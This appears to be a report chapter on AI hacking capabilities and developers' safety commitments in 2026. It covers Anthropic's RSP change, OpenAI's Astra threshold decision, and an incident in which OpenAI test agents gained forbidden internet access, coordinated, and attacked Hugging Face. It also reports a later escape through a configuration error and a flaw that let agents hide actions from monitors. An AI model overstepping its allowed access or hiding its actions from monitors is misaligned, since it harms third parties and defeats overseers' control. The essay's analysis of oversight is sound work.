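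Their main objection is that dangerous AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is so hard to obtain that governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals catch up within months. A government that wanted to hold back a capability for longer would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. They compare these restrictions with earlier US attempts to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. Courts and officials eventually reversed those attempts.

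Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead. For computer security, they want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, as well as technology companies. They would pay people who find and report flaws in a wider range of systems. Against biological attacks, they want better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

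They also cite the precedent of automated tools that have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years and that anyone could download. Defenders adopted the same tools and often had better access to their own systems than attackers did. This precedent is encouraging about the long run, but Project Glasswing's backlog shows its weakness. Better tools for finding flaws help defenders only if somebody has time to repair the flaws, and an attacker needs just one that remains unrepaired.

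Some general measures avoid that bottleneck. In October Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for unnecessary code that outsiders could reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote access, responded by putting about 20% of its code out of reach of users who haven't logged in. This lowers exposure, as Taleb prefers, because attackers who haven't logged in can't use flaws in that code, even ones the developers never find.

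In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they find the US government's work on resilience underwhelming. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order restricting a few AI companies needs only a decision by the president. They think this explains why extraordinary action looks attractive, but it also counts against their own proposal, which depends on policymaking that they say the United States does badly. Thompson's position has a weakness too, as they point out, because he is vague about the restrictions he has in mind.

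The US government later tried something close to the action Thompson had in mind. It issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, according to a statement Anthropic published. By late August the company was offering Mythos 5 to defenders again. A ban on all access keeps a model from attackers, but it also stops people from using the model to make repairs.

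Project Glasswing partly fits both sides. Anthropic restricted a dangerous model, which is close to what Thompson wants, but it did so voluntarily and used the delay to strengthen defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor want. Both call such projects important but insufficient. They estimate that restrictions give defenders a few months, which agrees with AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. On that timescale, the number of people making repairs matters more than the strictness of the restriction.

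### Forecasts, preparation and luck

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it had measured the ability in the model after building it. Forecasts of the date did little to give defenders time. AISI's two trends pointed in the right direction but implied a much weaker model in April. The faster trend was an internal estimate in February, so few people outside the institute could have planned around it.

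A forecast did shape Anthropic's response, though. Anthropic spent heavily on helping defenders because it expected others to catch up within months. If it had expected to stay ahead for five years, it could have let maintainers work through the reports at their own pace. Even a rough, short-range forecast about rivals was enough to show that repairs were urgent.

Preparation before April helped somewhat, because Anthropic could use existing security firms and rules for reporting flaws. But those rules dated from before AI could find flaws, and there were too few people to check and repair the flaws it found. Governments and software companies could have paid for more maintainers and faster repairs years earlier without any forecast about AI, since neglected open-source software was already a problem. That would probably have helped more in 2026 than correctly guessing that the jump would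 come in April.

The rest was luck, because the first developer to reach this level kept its model private and was willing to share it with defenders. If an open-weight developer had got there first and published its model at once, defenders would have had no head start. A power company that joined in June and had a tested way to install repairs within weeks could have found and fixed many flaws by November, but one that needed three years to replace its control systems could not have, however early it got access.

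## Capability thresholds and incident response at AI developers

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have tried to decide in advance how they will handle a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview. They promise to take certain protective measures if a model reaches a capability threshold. In 2026, this approach came under strain at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, calls these promises if-then commitments. As he describes them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must have protective measures Y in place, and must hold the model back until those measures are ready. Karnofsky thought that the best models of 2024 could not yet cause catastrophes, but that their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably.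 He presented the commitments as a way to prepare for this without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

People who disagree about when AI will gain a capability can still agree on what should happen when it does. Someone who expects AI to master hacking in 2045 can make the same commitment as someone who expects it in 2027, and gives up little in the meantime. But someone still has to choose the capabilities and start early on any measure with a long lead time. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve such preparation.

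OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level for hacking. One is to find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave a good deal to OpenAI's judgement. For example, the wording alone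 doesn't settle whether a model that broke into three out of ten well-protected systems would have reached the level.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version set out levels of capability and the protective measures each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

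Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with an appendix of commitments about competitors.

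In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in his own name, Karnofsky defended the change. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself to its commitments.

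The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. That may be right, but the change makes the policy much less useful to anyone else trying to plan. A government that had counted on a pause would have had to rewrite its plans in February, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy. A promise that depends on a significant lead may also apply very rarely, since the graders of AI 2027 estimated that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead of its rivals.

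The forum essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests a way to stop developers from changing their thresholds once models reach them. It asks readers to imagine the commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system behaves deceptively or breaks out of a test environment, and argues that developers should honour those now. Models have since done such things, so on this view the pause is overdue. However, the essay's list was written with knowledge of what models had already done, so hindsight may have shaped the choice of triggers.

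### Astra and the Critical level

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having High hacking capability. On 7 August, after a few days of testing the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI isolated and monitored Astra more strictly, increased protection of its parameters, and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

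OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold. Waiting for proof that the model was above it would have taken another 25 days. In Lohn's terms, OpenAI responded to the plausibility of the danger instead of the degree of belief in it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence published on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

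AFP reported that Astra's release began on 3 September. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It judged that Astra's other safeguards had reduced the risk enough for a general release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI relies on additional safeguards for such cases, including automated filters and stricter rules for suspicious accounts.

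OpenAI's response is the best example so far of a threshold working without a forecast. The company had written down the level beforehand, noticed that a model might have reached it, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. But OpenAI also ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and its own leaders make up the group that oversees the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relates that the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which is responsible for this work, in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

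A developer is also unusually well placed to wait for a warning sign, because it can hold back its own model until the safeguards are ready. The government with vulnerable power stations can't hold back the model, and it had only 27 days between OpenAI's first announcement and the release. OpenAI's threshold and delay don't restrain a rival whose model reaches the same level.

### The attack on Hugging Face

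While OpenAI was preparing to test Astra, some of its other models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability and were not supposed to have internet access. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

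| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An internal team sees forbidden internet use and messages between agents |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, but agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
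| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party's AI agent |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI had a sign of trouble nearly eight weeks before its own alarm went off. The team that saw it in May was not running the response in July, and the leaders who were did not know that agents had been exchanging messages. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The company could have prevented this without a better forecast, because it already had the information, but that information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

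Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. For four days after the disclosure, the victim and the police were dealing with an attack whose source even the developer had not identified. An emergency plan that begins with a call to the responsible developer would not have helped during that time. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

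OpenAI first stopped the tests. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it, according to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

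OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about a fifth to the computation used by the monitored work. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, and it is adding clearer rules on when to report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on investigating serious incidents and reporting them to outsiders.

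According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. They may do worse against a different attack, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs in May and the company's response after 13 July fall outside that period, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of both.

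### What the thresholds missed

The Critical level for hacking is defined by how skilled a model is. OpenAI had not placed any model at that level by July, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development did not yet apply. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. At the High level, the framework mainly covers what happens when a model reaches the public, but this model caused harm during a test, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its customers' models at the time would have prevented the attack.

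People had already imagined AI systems escaping from a test, and the forum essay's list for 2020 includes a small version of it. But OpenAI had tied its strictest precautions to a different measure. The company acknowledged this in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

Tests can also understate what models will do together. Testers usually score one agent at a time, while METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Suppose each agent had only a 0.5% chance of finding a way in. A tester who gave one agent 20 attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time. But if 700 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%, and if the agents could exchange messages, that one could share its method with the rest. OpenAI likewise reported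 that the agents achieved far more by sharing work than any one of them might have alone. A threshold based on single-agent scores would therefore miss some of the danger even if the tests were accurate.

OpenAI has since added tests of whether models stay within their instructions. One test gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' models have, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. Adding these tests is a sensible response to July's events, though Astra's result covers only the situations OpenAI thought to test.

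### Pauses and promises since October

Within weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI again suspended training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, with the internet blocked.

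Before restarting, OpenAI ran an exercise in which teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the world's web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released the fix.

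On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several further flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this. The company's wider search of its records has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which makes the Hugging Face attack look less like an isolated accident.

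In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop its models. The system can halt research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In July, however, eight days passed between the start of the attack and the alert, and a faster shutdown would have helped only once someone knew about the attack.

OpenAI is also moving from thresholds towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have to write down such an argument before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.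 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

A safety case requires the developer to explain why continuing work is acceptable, whereas a threshold lets work continue unless a test shows danger. This should catch some hazards that have no threshold of their own, although developers can only address dangers they have thought of. OpenAI has shown some willingness to act on the new standards by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

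Outsiders are also getting more access to AI developers' systems, but how much is disputed. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will see unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

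Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to widen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Her criticism is serious because some employees had seen signs of what went wrong in July, and an assessor who could talk freely to staff might have heard about them.

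Governments have mostly acted after incidents. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

Competition remains the hardest problem for all these promises, though the pauses of 2026 show that it doesn't prevent a developer from stopping briefly. OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for eleven days. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to safety incidents. All three pauses were shorter than the two months by which the graders thought the leading company might be ahead, and they don't show what a developer would do if the safeguards needed a year.

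OpenAI complained that its autumn pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had not known whether its rivals applied similar standards. It proposed common capability limits, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models exceeded each limit. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

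The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is another way of expressing the training loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 lowers perplexity from about 7.0 to 6.1. Developers can predict loss before they train a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so a company with a limit based on loss could know that a planned model would cross it and prepare safeguards before training began. A general measure like this also doesn't require anyone to have foreseen a particular hazard.

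But perplexity, like loss, is a poor guide to particular dangerous abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, because those figures come from its internal code, so a rival that doubted them would have little reason to stop at the same limit.
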